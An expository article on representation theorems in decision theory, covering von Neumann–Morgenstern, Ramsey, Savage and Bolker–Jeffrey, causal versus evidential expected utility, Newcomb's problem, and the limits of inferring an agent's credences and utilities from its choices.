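# Representation theorems for causal decision theory, and recovering an agent's credences and utilities from its choices

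## What does a representation theorem claim to recover from choices?

In decision theory, a representation theorem proves that if an agent's preferences meet certain conditions, there are probabilities and utilities relative to which the agent always prefers the option with the higher expected utility. An option's expected utility is the average utility of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. On the usual reading, the probabilities are the agent's credences (its degrees of belief, on a scale from 0 to 1) and the utilities are the strengths of its desires. The theorem then takes us from a ranking of options, which choices can at least partly reveal, to numbers for states of mind that nobody observes directly. Baccelli and Mongin (2016) describe such theorems as clarifying the equivalence between relational statements, typically about preference, and numerical statements,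 typically about utility.

Frank Ramsey sketched a theorem of this kind in 1926. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published theirs in 1944, and Leonard Savage published his in 1954. In the 1960s, Ethan Bolker proved the theorem that underlies Richard Jeffrey's decision theory. Causal decision theory, which judges an act by what it would cause rather than by what it indicates, dates from the 1970s, and its critics objected that it had no such theorem. In *A Foundation for Causal Decision Theory*, Armendt (1986) reports the philosopher Ellery Eells's complaint that without a theorem, nothing guaranteed that the theory applied broadly, and supplies one.

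### A decision and its parts

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of someone deciding whether to take an umbrella on a long walk. The walker has two available acts, taking the umbrella and leaving it. There are two states of the world, rain and no rain, which the walker cannot control. An act and a state together determine an outcome, and each outcome has a utility, which measures how strongly the walker desires it.

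| | Rain (credence 0.6) | No rain (credence 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Take umbrella | dry but encumbered: 5 | dry but encumbered: 5 |
| Leave umbrella | wet: 0 | dry and free: 10 |

Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. So a walker with these credences and utilities who maximises expected utility takes the umbrella.

That calculation runs from attitudes to choice. Recovering the attitudes requires running it backwards, starting from a preference relation, which is the agent's ranking of options. The agent may rank X at least as good as Y, Y at least as good as X, or both, in which case the agent is indifferent between them. Theorists disagree about what a preference is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers take it to be a judgement that explains what an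 agent chooses, while the "revealed preference" approach popular among economists identifies it with the choices or the disposition to make them.

### Existence, uniqueness and two kinds of condition

The simplest representation theorem involves no probabilities. Suppose an agent ranks a finite set of options, and the ranking is complete (it compares every pair) and transitive (if X is at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z). Then there is a function u such that u(X) ≥ u(Y) exactly when X is at least as good as Y. This is the existence part of the theorem. The uniqueness part specifies which other functions also represent the ranking, namely all those that keep the options in the same order. The numbers therefore convey only order, as on Mohs's scale of mineral hardness, where talc scores 1 and topaz 8. The scores show that topaz scratches talc,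 but the seven-point difference doesn't measure how much harder topaz is.

An ordering of outcomes is not enough for decisions under uncertainty. If the walker's utilities change from 5, 0 and 10 to 4, 2 and 8, the order of the three outcomes stays the same. But taking the umbrella now scores 4 and leaving it scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so leaving it becomes the better choice. The relative sizes of the gaps between utilities therefore matter too. For this reason, a theorem for expected utility usually aims at utilities that are unique up to positive affine transformation, which means that u can be replaced by au + b, with a positive. This changes the unit and the zero point but leaves every verdict the same. For credences, the usual aim is a single probability function. Savage's and Armendt's theorems achieve both aims, while Bolker's achieves neither in general.

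The uniqueness part of the theorem matters because, if the theorem established only existence, two very different probability functions might fit the same ranking. One might give rain a probability of 0.6 and the other 0.2, and the ranking would not determine whether the agent expected rain.

The proofs need two kinds of conditions. Rationality conditions are those that theorists defend as demands of reason. The standard example is transitivity, which is usually defended with the money pump. Suppose an agent finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, yet strictly prefers A to C. If it starts with A, it will swap A for B, then B for C, and then pay a small fee to swap C for A. It ends up with A again but has lost the fee.

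Structural conditions make the set of options or propositions rich enough for the proof to work, and an agent can fail them without being unreasonable. For instance, Savage requires that the agent not be indifferent between all its options. A person who was indifferent to everything would not be irrational, but we could not infer their beliefs from their choices. Savage also needs events of arbitrarily small probability. Bolker's corresponding condition is that the set of propositions be atomless, meaning that every proposition of positive probability splits into less probable ones that still have positive probability. One can picture a coin being tossed repeatedly, with each toss splitting every possibility in two.

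Armendt acknowledges that his theorem makes strong assumptions about agents. They must have preferences over every lottery that can be built from the propositions they care about, and they must be able to distinguish lotteries whose odds differ by any amount, however small. No human being meets these conditions. He suggests reading them as "embeddability conditions", meaning that a rational person's incomplete preferences should fit inside some structure that meets them. He adds that these preferences are dispositions, which an agent can have without ever having considered the choice.

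Whether rationality requires completeness may depend on what a preference is. If a preference is a disposition to choose, an agent who must choose satisfies completeness automatically. If it is a judgement, an agent might have no view on whether two more people learning to read is better than two more people living to sixty, and it is not obvious that rationality requires one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most decision theorists accept Jeffrey's compromise, which allows an agent to have gaps in its preferences as long as it could fill them without violating the other requirements of rationality.

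### Three things people do with the theorems

Ramsey wanted to measure belief at a time when many doubted that degrees of belief were fit for use in philosophy unless someone could tie them to behaviour. Buchak's *Decision Theory* gives a simple case of his method. A person wants a prize and does not care in itself how a coin lands. They are offered two gambles, one that gives them the prize on heads and another that gives it on tails. If they are indifferent between the gambles, they believe in heads to degree 0.5, and if they prefer the heads gamble, they think heads is more likely than tails. Nobody has to know beforehand how much they value the prize. Davidson and Suppes took up the project in *A Finitistic Axiomatization of Subjective Probability and Utility* (1956), after running experiments with human subjects, and looked for axioms closer to what an experimenter can set up.

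Other philosophers use the theorems to justify expected utility as a norm. Their argument has three premises, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes, slightly modified, from Lyle Zynda. The first is that the axioms of the theorem are the axioms of rational preference. The second is that anyone whose preferences obey the axioms can be represented as having probabilistic credences and maximising expected utility. The third is that anyone who can be represented this way really has those credences and prefers acts with higher expected utility. It follows that people who fail to maximise expected utility violate some axiom of rational preference. The theorem establishes only the second premise. The other two need separate arguments, and the third is contentious because, as Meacham and Weisberg (2011) argue in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, someone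 can be representable as maximising expected utility without actually maximising it.

The most ambitious use of a representation theorem is to define what it is to have beliefs and desires, not just to measure them. In *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation*, Elliott (2021) describes and rejects the usual version of this idea, which is that when a person's choice dispositions satisfy the axioms, their beliefs and desires just are the ones under which those dispositions maximise expected utility. Suppose someone who is confused about betting bets as if heads had probability 0.6, although the evidence of past tosses has left them only 0.4 confident. If the theorem is used to measure their credence in heads, its result of 0.6 is wrong, but if it defines credence, 0.6 is correct by definition.

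### Two rules for expected utility

So far "expected utility" has passed for one thing. There are two, and the rest of the subject turns on the difference. They differ in the probability that goes with each state S when one evaluates an act A. The first is the act's news value:

V(A) = Σ P(S | A) · u(A and S)

The sum runs over the states, and P(S | A) is the agent's credence in S conditional on A. V measures how welcome the news would be that one was going to do A. Evidential decision theory, Jeffrey's theory, tells an agent to maximise it. Causal decision theory tells the agent to maximise the act's efficacy value:

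U(A) = Σ P(S) · u(A and S), for states S outside the agent's control

Here the credence in each state is unconditional. If the act and state together do not determine the outcome, u(A and S) is an average over the possible outcomes. The letters V and U come from Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who wrote the founding paper of the causal theory in the 1970s. The formula above is closer to the versions of Brian Skyrms and David Lewis. When the act provides no evidence about the state, P(S | A) equals P(S) and the two rules agree. Carrying an umbrella neither causes rain nor indicates it, so both rules give the walker 5 and 4.

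The rule works only with the restriction to states outside the agent's control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* opens with a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether she is going to pass the exam or fail it. Suppose passing is worth 10 and studying lowers utility by 1. If the states are "pass" and "fail" and p is her unconditional credence in passing, studying scores 10p − 1 and not studying scores 10p, so not studying scores higher by 1 whatever p is. The mistake is in the choice of states, because whether she passes is not outside her control.

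Lewis's remedy is to use dependency hypotheses as the states. A dependency hypothesis is a full account of how the things an agent cares about depend on what the agent does. Suppose the student has credence 0.6 that she will pass if and only if she studies, 0.3 that she will pass regardless and 0.1 that she will fail regardless. Then U is 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × (−1) = 8 for studying and 0.3 × 10 = 3 for not studying. If her choice is no evidence about which hypothesis is true, V has the same values.

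### Newcomb's problem

The two rules can recommend different acts when an act is evidence for a state it does not cause. Robert Nozick introduced the standard case to philosophy in 1969 and named it after the physicist William Newcomb. An agent can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one. The transparent box holds $1,000, and the opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor has already forecast the choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted that the agent would take that box alone. The agent knows all this and is confident that nobody will tamper with the boxes.

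| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Armendt works the case with a predictor who has been right 90% of the time, and lets dollars stand in for utility. Conditional on taking one box, the agent's credence that the opaque box is full is 0.9, and conditional on taking both it is 0.1. The news values are:

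V(one box) = 0.9 × 1,000,000 + 0.1 × 0 = 900,000

V(both boxes) = 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 1,001,000 = 101,000

For the efficacy values, let q be the agent's unconditional credence that the opaque box is full. The predictor has come and gone, so the contents are outside the agent's control:

U(one box) = 1,000,000q

U(both boxes) = 1,000(1 − q) + 1,001,000q = 1,000,000q + 1,000

Taking both boxes scores exactly 1,000 higher than taking one, whatever q is. With these payoffs, V favours taking one box whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%, so the rules conflict even if the predictor is only slightly better than chance.

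In Armendt's second, less fanciful case, a gene disposes people both to smoke and to develop cancer, and smoking itself is harmless, as the statistician R. A. Fisher once proposed. Armendt assigns a utility of 2 to the pleasure of a cigarette and −1,000 to cancer. With his credences, V is about −738 for smoking and −260 for refraining, so an agent who follows V gives up the cigarette, although this would not remove the gene. U is higher for smoking by a little under 2, whatever the agent's credence in having the gene.

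Armendt thinks that V gives the wrong answer in both cases. But Terry Horgan and Paul Horwich, among others, defend taking one box, mainly because people who do so end up richer. Causal decision theorists reply that the problem is an odd one that rewards irrationality. Who is right hardly matters for recovering attitudes from choices, since two agents with the same credences and utilities could still choose differently here by combining them differently.

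### One choice, three unknowns

A single choice depends on what an agent believes, what it desires and the rule by which it combines the two, so an observer cannot determine the agent's beliefs and desires from that choice alone. If the walker takes the umbrella, the walker may have credence 0.6 in rain and assign getting wet a utility of 0, as in the table. But a walker who has credence 0.2 in rain and assigns getting wet a utility of −20 reaches the same totals, 5 for taking the umbrella and 0.2 × (−20) + 0.8 × 10 = 4 for leaving it.

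In Newcomb's problem, an agent's choice also leaves its decision rule uncertain. An agent that takes both boxes may be maximising U, or it may be maximising V while believing that the predictor does no better than chance. It may also maximise V and believe, as in Eells's defence of evidential decision theory, that knowing its own beliefs and desires already tells it whatever its choice could reveal about the prediction. An agent that takes one box may be maximising V, or it may be maximising U while believing that its choice affects what is in the opaque box. It may also maximise U with ordinary causal beliefs but dislike taking both boxes so much that the extra $1,000 does not make up for it.

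The theorems separate belief from desire by using many choices together, arranged so that one factor cancels. In Ramsey's coin example, both gambles offer the same prize, so its size doesn't affect the comparison. But inferring a credence from the choice still requires assuming a decision rule. If the person maximises U, indifference between the gambles means equal credence in heads and tails. If the person maximises V, it means only that their credence in heads conditional on picking the heads gamble equals their credence in tails conditional on picking the tails gamble. These conditions usually coincide, but they may not for someone who regards their own hunches about coins as good evidence. Both of that person's conditional credences could be 0.9 while their unconditional credence in heads was 0.7.

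Lewis went further, arguing that many rival systems of belief and desire would fit the complete facts about an agent's evidence and choices, even if the agent maximised expected utility perfectly and learned from evidence exactly as probability theory prescribes. Many philosophers take theorems like Savage's to show the opposite for agents who satisfy the axioms. Elliott agrees with Lewis and attributes the apparent conflict to the word "choice", which refers to something much stranger in the theorems than in Lewis's account of how people interpret one another.

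## How do von Neumann–Morgenstern and Savage turn preferences into numbers?

In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), von Neumann and Morgenstern consider an agent who ranks lotteries with stated odds, such as a 0.7 chance of one outcome and a 0.3 chance of another. The agent accepts these odds, so its probabilities are already known and the theorem recovers only its utilities. Ramsey and Savage start without stated odds and recover credences as well.

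### Utilities from lotteries

The lottery pX + (1 − p)Y gives X with probability p and Y otherwise. X and Y may be lotteries themselves, like a raffle whose prizes are tickets in another raffle, and the agent cares only about the final odds. In their usual modern form, von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms require the agent's ranking of lotteries to be complete, transitive, continuous and independent. Continuity means that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then pA + (1 − p)C is exactly as good as B for some p strictly between 0 and 1. Independence means that X is at least as good as Y exactly when pX + (1 − p)Z is at least as good as pY + (1 − p)Z, for every lottery Z and every p above 0. So the agent can ignore a component that two lotteries share when comparing them.

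If a ranking satisfies these axioms, there is a function u from outcomes to numbers such that X is at least as good as Y exactly when X's expected utility is at least as high as Y's. This function is unique up to positive affine transformation.

*The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage 1972) restates von Neumann and Morgenstern's proof. The proof assumes there is a best outcome and a worst one, assigns them utilities of 1 and 0, and calibrates other outcomes against gambles between the two. Independence implies that the agent prefers gambles with a larger chance of the best outcome. Continuity implies that, for any outcome B in between, the agent is indifferent between B and one of these gambles. There can be only one such gamble, because the agent prefers any with a larger chance of the best outcome. That gamble's chance of the best outcome is u(B), the utility of B. For example, if the agent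 is indifferent between B for certain and a gamble with a 0.7 chance of the best outcome, then u(B) = 0.7.

We still have to show that the agent ranks lotteries by averaging these numbers. Suppose another outcome, C, is exactly as good as a 0.4 chance of the best outcome, and consider an even chance of B or C. By independence, we can replace B with a 0.7 chance of the best outcome and C with a 0.4 chance without making the lottery better or worse. The total chance of the best outcome is then 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.55, which is also the expected utility of the original lottery. Every lottery reduces to a chance of the best outcome in this way, and the agent prefers larger chances.

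The proof works without a best or worst outcome. Any two outcomes of unequal rank can serve as 0 and 1, and the scale extends beyond them. For instance, if the outcome at 1 is as good as a gamble with equal chances of D and the outcome at 0, then u(D) = 2. The same comparisons show that utilities are unique once we choose values for two outcomes of unequal rank. If another function v represents the ranking, then v(B) must equal 0.7 × v(best) + 0.3 × v(worst), and a similar equation holds for every other outcome.

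Calibration also lets us check a proposed utility function against what someone would accept. In the eighteenth century, Daniel Bernoulli suggested that, as a rule of thumb, the utility of wealth is its logarithm. Savage considers a man whose total wealth is $1 million. The base-10 logarithms of $10,000, $1 million and $100 million are 4, 6 and 8, so the utility of his present wealth is exactly halfway between the utilities of the other two amounts. By this rule, he should be indifferent between keeping what he has and tossing a coin to decide whether he ends up with $10,000 or $100 million, which Savage finds preposterous.

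Continuity excludes infinite utilities. If death were infinitely bad, no ordinary benefit would be worth even a tiny chance of it. Savage grants that people often talk about death this way, but he observes that anyone who would cross the street to greet a friend does not treat death as infinitely bad.

### Ramsey's proposition of credence one half

Ramsey's coin example assumed that the person did not care in itself how the coin landed. He called a proposition of this kind ethically neutral, meaning that its truth or falsity makes no difference to how good any outcome is. The test for a credence of one half is the same for any such proposition p. The person must be indifferent between "X if p is true, Y otherwise" and "Y if p is true, X otherwise", where X and Y are outcomes they do not rank equally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* show why. Writing c for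 the person's credence in p, indifference means:

c · u(X) + (1 − c) · u(Y) = c · u(Y) + (1 − c) · u(X)

This rearranges to (2c − 1)(u(X) − u(Y)) = 0. Since u(X) and u(Y) differ, c must be 0.5.

The result depends on neutrality. Suppose p is the proposition that the person's football team will win, and the prize is a team scarf, which is worth 10 to them if the team wins and 5 if it loses. If c is their credence in a win, they will be indifferent between getting the scarf if the team wins and getting it if the team loses when 10c = 5(1 − c), so c is one third.

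Once Ramsey has a neutral proposition p with credence one half, he can use it to measure utilities. He assigns a utility of 1 to a good outcome and 0 to a bad one. An outcome that is exactly as good as "the good outcome if p, the bad one otherwise" then has a utility of 0.5. Repeating the procedure between 0 and 0.5, and between 0.5 and 1, gives 0.25 and 0.75, and he can continue as finely as the available outcomes allow.

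We can then use the utilities to measure every other credence. If a person is indifferent between an outcome of utility 0.6 and a gamble that gives the good outcome if it rains and the bad one otherwise, their credence in rain is 0.6. Rain need not be ethically neutral, because Ramsey includes the weather in the description of the outcomes. But the calculation assumes that the person's credences in a proposition and its negation sum to 1, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes.

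In *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality*, Elliott calls the theorem Ramsey sketched somewhat incomplete and offers a new one that does not use ethically neutral propositions.

### Savage's acts

In *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, Bradley (2015) credits Ramsey with the first axiomatic derivation of expected utility but traces modern decision theory to Savage. Savage's framework consists of states of the world, outcomes (which he calls consequences) and acts. He illustrates it with a cook who has broken five good eggs into a bowl and must decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten.

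| | Sixth egg good | Sixth egg rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | six-egg omelette | no omelette, five good eggs destroyed |
| Break it into a saucer | six-egg omelette, saucer to wash | five-egg omelette, saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | five-egg omelette, one good egg destroyed | five-egg omelette |

Savage defines an act as a function that assigns an outcome to each state. The agent must rank all such functions, including those it could never perform. The table's six outcomes and two states give 36 acts, although the cook has only three options.

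His first postulate, P1, is that this ranking is complete and transitive. Even a small ranking can be hard to observe. A hot man who would most like a swim, then a shower, then a beer will choose the swim, which doesn't show how he ranks the other two. Savage reports a solution by W. Allen Wallis, which is to have the man rank all three, then draw two at random and give him the one he ranked higher. Since any pair might come up, he does best to rank them truthfully.

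P2 is Savage's version of independence. He motivates it with a businessman who would buy a property if he knew that the Republicans would win the next election, and would also buy it if he knew that the Democrats would win. The businessman concludes that he should buy without waiting for the result. Savage calls this reasoning the sure-thing principle. P2 says that if two acts have the same outcomes whenever an event B fails to happen, the agent's preference between them depends only on their outcomes when B happens, so replacing the shared outcomes with any other shared outcomes leaves the preference unchanged. This lets Savage define what the agent prefers given B. Many people's choices in an experiment by Maurice Allais appear to violate P2.

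Savage ranks outcomes using constant acts, which yield the same outcome in every state. One outcome ranks above another if the agent prefers the constant act that yields the first. Under P3, this ranking holds given any event, unless the agent regards the event as virtually impossible.

### From bets to credences

Savage next asks how we could discover which of two events a person considers more probable. Suppose someone is holding a brown egg and a white one. We ask them to choose an egg and offer them a dollar if it is good. Whatever happens, we replace both eggs with good ones, so the person has no other stake in whether the original eggs are good. If they choose the brown egg, they think it at least as likely to be good as the white one.

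Under P4, the person would bet on the same egg if the prize were a penny, or anything else worth having. P5 rules out an agent who is indifferent to everything, so some prize must be worth having.

Together, P1 to P5 yield a ranking of events by probability. This ranking is complete and transitive, and no event ranks below an impossible one. It is also additive, which means that if A is at least as probable as B, and D cannot happen together with either, then "A or D" is at least as probable as "B or D". A person who would rather bet on A than on B would still prefer the bet on A if both bets also paid the same prize when D happens.

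A ranking alone doesn't determine numerical credences, because someone who finds rain more probable than no rain could have a credence of 0.51 or 0.99. Savage's P6 helps determine the number. If the agent strictly prefers one act to another, P6 requires that for any outcome, however good or bad, the states can be divided into finitely many cells so small that changing either act to yield that outcome throughout any one cell would preserve the strict preference. Bruno de Finetti had assumed directly that the world divides into arbitrarily many equally probable events. Savage expected critics to call that assumption ad hoc, and thought P6 easier to accept. One can get small enough cells by tossing a coin, even a biased one, enough times and letting each possible sequence of heads and tails be a cell. Combined with the other postulates, P6 still implies de Finetti's assumption.

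Suppose someone will draw one of ten numbered tickets from a hat, and the walker deciding whether to take an umbrella would get £100 if a chosen ticket is drawn. The walker doesn't care which ticket is chosen, so the walker considers all ten equally probable and gives each a probability of 0.1. If the walker is also indifferent between getting £100 if it rains and getting £100 if any of tickets 1 to 6 is drawn, the walker's credence in rain is 0.6.

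There may be no exact match. The walker might prefer the bet on rain to a bet on six tickets but prefer a bet on seven tickets to the bet on rain. Then the credence lies between 0.6 and 0.7, and using a hundred tickets would locate it to within a hundredth. Savage turns this into a definition. Divide the states into n cells that are as nearly equal in probability as the proof requires, and let k(B, n) be the largest number of cells that together are no more probable than B. Then:

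P(B) = the limit of k(B, n)/n as n grows

Only one probability function fits the agent's comparisons, because any other would have to lie within the same narrowing bounds. Savage claims only that its values add up over finitely many mutually exclusive events. Mathematicians usually extend this to infinite sequences of such events, but Savage knew of no argument that rationality requires it.

### From credences to utilities

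Once Savage has derived the agent's probabilities, he can use von Neumann and Morgenstern's method to derive utilities. He proves that if two acts yield the same finite set of outcomes with the same probabilities, the agent is indifferent between them, no matter which events lead to which outcomes. Acts therefore behave like lotteries, except that their probabilities come from the agent's preferences. Suppose the walker is indifferent between being dry but encumbered and an act that leaves the walker dry and free on tickets 1 to 5 and wet on tickets 6 to 10. If being wet has a utility of 0 and being dry and free has a utility of 1, then being dry but encumbered has a utility of 0.5, or 5 on a scale from 0 to 10.

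P7 extends the result to acts with infinitely many possible outcomes. Under P7, if every possible outcome of g is at least as good as the act f, then g is at least as good as f, and if every possible outcome of g is at least as bad as f, then g is at least as bad as f. By the completed theorem, an agent whose preferences satisfy all seven postulates ranks acts by expected utility, relative to a single probability function and a utility function that is unique up to positive affine transformation.

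### What Savage has to assume

Bradley thinks only transitivity and the sure-thing principle are unambiguous candidates for principles of rational preference. Completeness and the requirement to rank every function from states to outcomes are structural, as are P5 and P6. He regards P4 as a constraint on how preference should fit with belief, and P3 as a constraint on how to describe outcomes.

Constant acts cause the most trouble. In one of Savage's examples, a person going on a picnic can afford either a bathing suit or a tennis racket. They prefer the bathing suit, but would prefer the racket if they learned that the picnic would not be near water. If owning the suit and owning the racket were outcomes, this would violate P3. Savage responds that they are acts, and that the outcomes are experiences such as having a refreshing swim with friends, or sitting on a beach with a new racket while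 one's friends swim. Preferences between outcomes this specific stay the same whatever the person learns about the picnic's location. But the theory then requires a constant act that yields a refreshing swim even in states where the picnic is nowhere near water. The omelette table has the same problem, since the constant act for one of its outcomes would destroy a good sixth egg even when the sixth egg is rotten.

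Robert Aumann raised this objection in a letter to Savage in 1971. Savage replied that such acts serve as something like "construction lines in geometry", and that a person can say whether an act would be attractive without being able to perform it. Bradley thinks Savage underestimates the problem. When someone considers buying life insurance, the relevant outcome is being dead with the policy paid out, and no act could produce that outcome in a state where they are alive. Even if they could form a preference about it, Bradley sees no reason for that preference to be the same given that they are alive as given that they are dead.

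P3 fixes only the order of outcomes across states. Savage also assigns each outcome the same utility in every state, which the postulates alone do not require. His states must also be outside the agent's control. A fire does not meet this condition if buying insurance makes a homeowner careless. In Bradley's view, Savage's requirements are hard to satisfy together, because coarse descriptions of outcomes make it easier to say which outcome an act yields in each state, while fine descriptions make it easier to give an outcome the same utility in every state.

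The need for endlessly divisible events is less troubling, since coin tosses can supply them, but it has a surprising consequence. After the first edition appeared, Savage and Peter Fishburn discovered that the seven postulates imply that utility is bounded. This excludes gambles like a St Petersburg game with prizes in utility, which yields 2 units with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, objects that theories of this kind exclude such cases without explaining why utility should stop at one value rather than another.

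### Small worlds

Taken literally, Savage's theory describes a person who makes a single decision, choosing a plan for their whole life that accounts for every possible state of the world. Savage calls this "utterly ridiculous" and says that nobody could plan even a picnic that way. In practice, we apply the theory to what he calls small worlds, which are simplified problems that leave out most of what might matter, such as the cook's problem with its two states and six outcomes.

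Small worlds pose a difficulty because their outcomes are themselves uncertain. In Savage's example, Jones can spend $1,000 on a sedan, spend it on a convertible, or keep the money. How much he will enjoy the convertible depends on whether he can arrange a long holiday somewhere warm, and how much he will value the money depends on whether there is inflation or an illness in the family. In the full problem, which Savage calls the grand world, the convertible is therefore an act whose results vary from state to state, even though Jones's decision looks like a choice among three sure things.

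This can distort the credences the theorem recovers. Suppose Jones has a credence of 0.5 that he will get his holiday, and the convertible is worth 3 to him if he does and 1 if he doesn't. Winning nothing is worth 0 either way. A bet that pays the convertible if he gets the holiday is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 to him. A raffle ticket for the convertible is worth its chance of winning times 2, the car's average value. Jones will therefore find the bet as good as a raffle ticket with a 0.75 chance of winning. An observer who treats the convertible as a fixed outcome will conclude that Jones's credence in the holiday is 0.75.

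If the only prizes are the convertible and nothing, Jones's preferences can satisfy all of Savage's postulates, so the observer will see no sign of the error. Savage proves that the utilities in such cases are correct even though the probabilities may be wrong. A further prize whose value did not depend on the holiday would expose the mistake, because Jones would be indifferent between a bet on the holiday for that prize and a raffle for it at even odds. But to know that a prize is suitable, the observer would need to know how its value varies across the grand world, which the small world was meant to make unnecessary. Savage thought the observer was unlikely to be misled, but he could find no usable test for the problem and called this "ground for caution".

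## What does the Bolker–Jeffrey theorem recover, and why are its credences not unique?

Savage's theorem requires an agent to rank acts it could never perform. In *The Logic of Decision* (1965), Richard Jeffrey avoids this by dropping the division into acts, states and outcomes. In his theory all three are propositions, and the agent ranks them all together. Ethan Bolker proved the theorem for such rankings as a result in pure mathematics in *Functions resembling quotients of measures* (1966), and interpreted it for decision theory in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability* (1967). The theorem recovers credences and utilities together, but it determines neither as tightly as Savage's does.

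### Acts, states and outcomes as propositions

We can think of a proposition, such as "I have a refreshing swim with friends", as the set of possible worlds in which it is true. An act is a proposition that the agent can make true. The agent has a credence in every proposition, including those about its own acts, and it ranks every proposition it considers possible. Ranking A above B means preferring the news that A is true to the news that B is true.

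The number that represents a proposition's place in this ranking is its news value, V, which Jeffrey calls its desirability. If A and B cannot both be true, then:

V(A or B) = [P(A)V(A) + P(B)V(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

So the desirability of a disjunction is the average of the desirabilities of its parts, weighted by how likely each part is if the disjunction is true. Suppose a swimmer has a 0.1 chance of getting cramp, and a swim has a desirability of −20 with cramp and 10 without. The desirability of swimming is then 0.1 × (−20) + 0.9 × 10 = 7.

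Savage gave a swim as an example of an outcome. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, objects that how good a swim is depends on how likely one is to get cramp, how bad cramp is depends on how likely one is to drown, and so on. Bolker's theorem assumes that every proposition splits further in this way, so no proposition's desirability is independent of the agent's credences.

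Every way of splitting a proposition gives it the same desirability, so the agent doesn't need to find states outside its control. The student deciding whether to study can use "pass" and "fail" as her states after all. Jeffrey's equation uses her credence in passing conditional on each act, so studying still scores 8 and not studying 3.

The agent also doesn't have to consider gambles it believes impossible, such as one that yields fine weather tomorrow if a coin lands heads. Jeffrey's agent keeps its actual beliefs about what causes what, which Jeffrey considered the main advantage of his theory. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* defends the framework for the same reason, and because it lets agents have beliefs about themselves, such as "I will pick up the pen". Isaac Levi objected that credences in one's own acts make no sense. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's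 *Notes to Decision Theory*, James Joyce and Wlodek Rabinowicz replied that such credences do make sense and that deliberation often needs them.

A ranking of news can differ from a ranking of options for choice. In one of Broome's examples, a version of Newcomb's problem, a government is deciding whether to expand the money supply, and the public has probably predicted what it will do. Expansion causes inflation if the public expected it and higher employment if not. Holding back changes nothing if the public expected it and causes a depression if not. Expanding has the better result whatever the public expects, but learning that the government will hold back is better news, because it probably means no change rather than inflation. Broome concludes that Jeffrey's theory is sound as a theory of how good things would be, even if it fails as a theory of what to do. An observer can therefore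 infer the ranking that Bolker's theorem needs from an agent's choices only if the agent chooses by news value.

### Bolker's conditions

Bolker requires the propositions to form a Boolean algebra, so it contains the negation of every proposition in it and the disjunction of any two. The algebra must also be complete, which here means that it contains the disjunction of any collection of mutually exclusive propositions, even an infinite one. It must also be atomless, which means that every proposition in it except the contradiction can be split into more specific ones without end. Coin tosses can supply these splits, as they did for Savage. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) uses the same structure to model agents that divide coarse propositions into finer ones as they come to understand what they value.

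The agent's ranking of these propositions, excluding the impossible one, must be complete, transitive and continuous. Continuity means roughly that if a proposition grows or shrinks step by step towards a limit, its rank approaches the rank of that limit.

The next condition is averaging. If A and B cannot both be true and A is better than B, then "A or B" must rank strictly between them. If A and B are equally good, "A or B" must be equally good too. For example, someone who would rather hear that a friend is coming on Saturday than on Sunday should rank the news that the friend is coming on one of those days in between. Averaging resembles von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence condition but is much weaker, because the agent never has to mix two propositions in arbitrary proportions. It doesn't directly conflict with the choices in Allais's experiment.

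Averaging excludes propositions with a credence of zero. If P(B) were zero, Jeffrey's equation would make "A or B" exactly as good as A, even if B were much worse. Bolker leaves such propositions out of the algebra. But then an agent that is certain what it will do cannot rank its other options. Joyce (1999), in *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*, finds this unsatisfactory, since someone who is sure of doing A may still think B would have been better than C.

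### Testing for equal credences

Bolker's last condition, impartiality, concerns a test for whether an agent considers two equally desirable propositions equally probable. Suppose someone is waiting for a parcel that will arrive on one day this week. Monday and Tuesday would be equally good, with a desirability of 10, and Wednesday would be too late, with a desirability of 0. The person's credences are 0.4 for Monday, 0.2 for Tuesday and 0.2 for Wednesday. Then:

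V(Monday or Wednesday) = (0.4 × 10 + 0.2 × 0) / 0.6 ≈ 6.7

V(Tuesday or Wednesday) = (0.2 × 10 + 0.2 × 0) / 0.4 = 5

The person prefers hearing "Monday or Wednesday" to hearing "Tuesday or Wednesday", because Monday is more probable than Tuesday and so the bad day is less likely given the first report. If Monday and Tuesday were equally probable, the person would be indifferent. An observer who knows only the person's ranking can therefore compare the person's credences in Monday and Tuesday.

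Impartiality requires the test for equal credences to give the same result whichever third proposition the observer uses, as long as it is incompatible with the other two and differs from them in desirability. If the person is indifferent when the third proposition is Wednesday, they must also be indifferent when it is Thursday.

Splitting propositions extends the test to probability ratios. If the person doesn't care how a fair coin lands, and "Monday and heads" passes the test for being as probable as Tuesday, then Monday is twice as probable as Tuesday. But the test works only for equally desirable propositions, so it cannot directly compare Monday with Wednesday.

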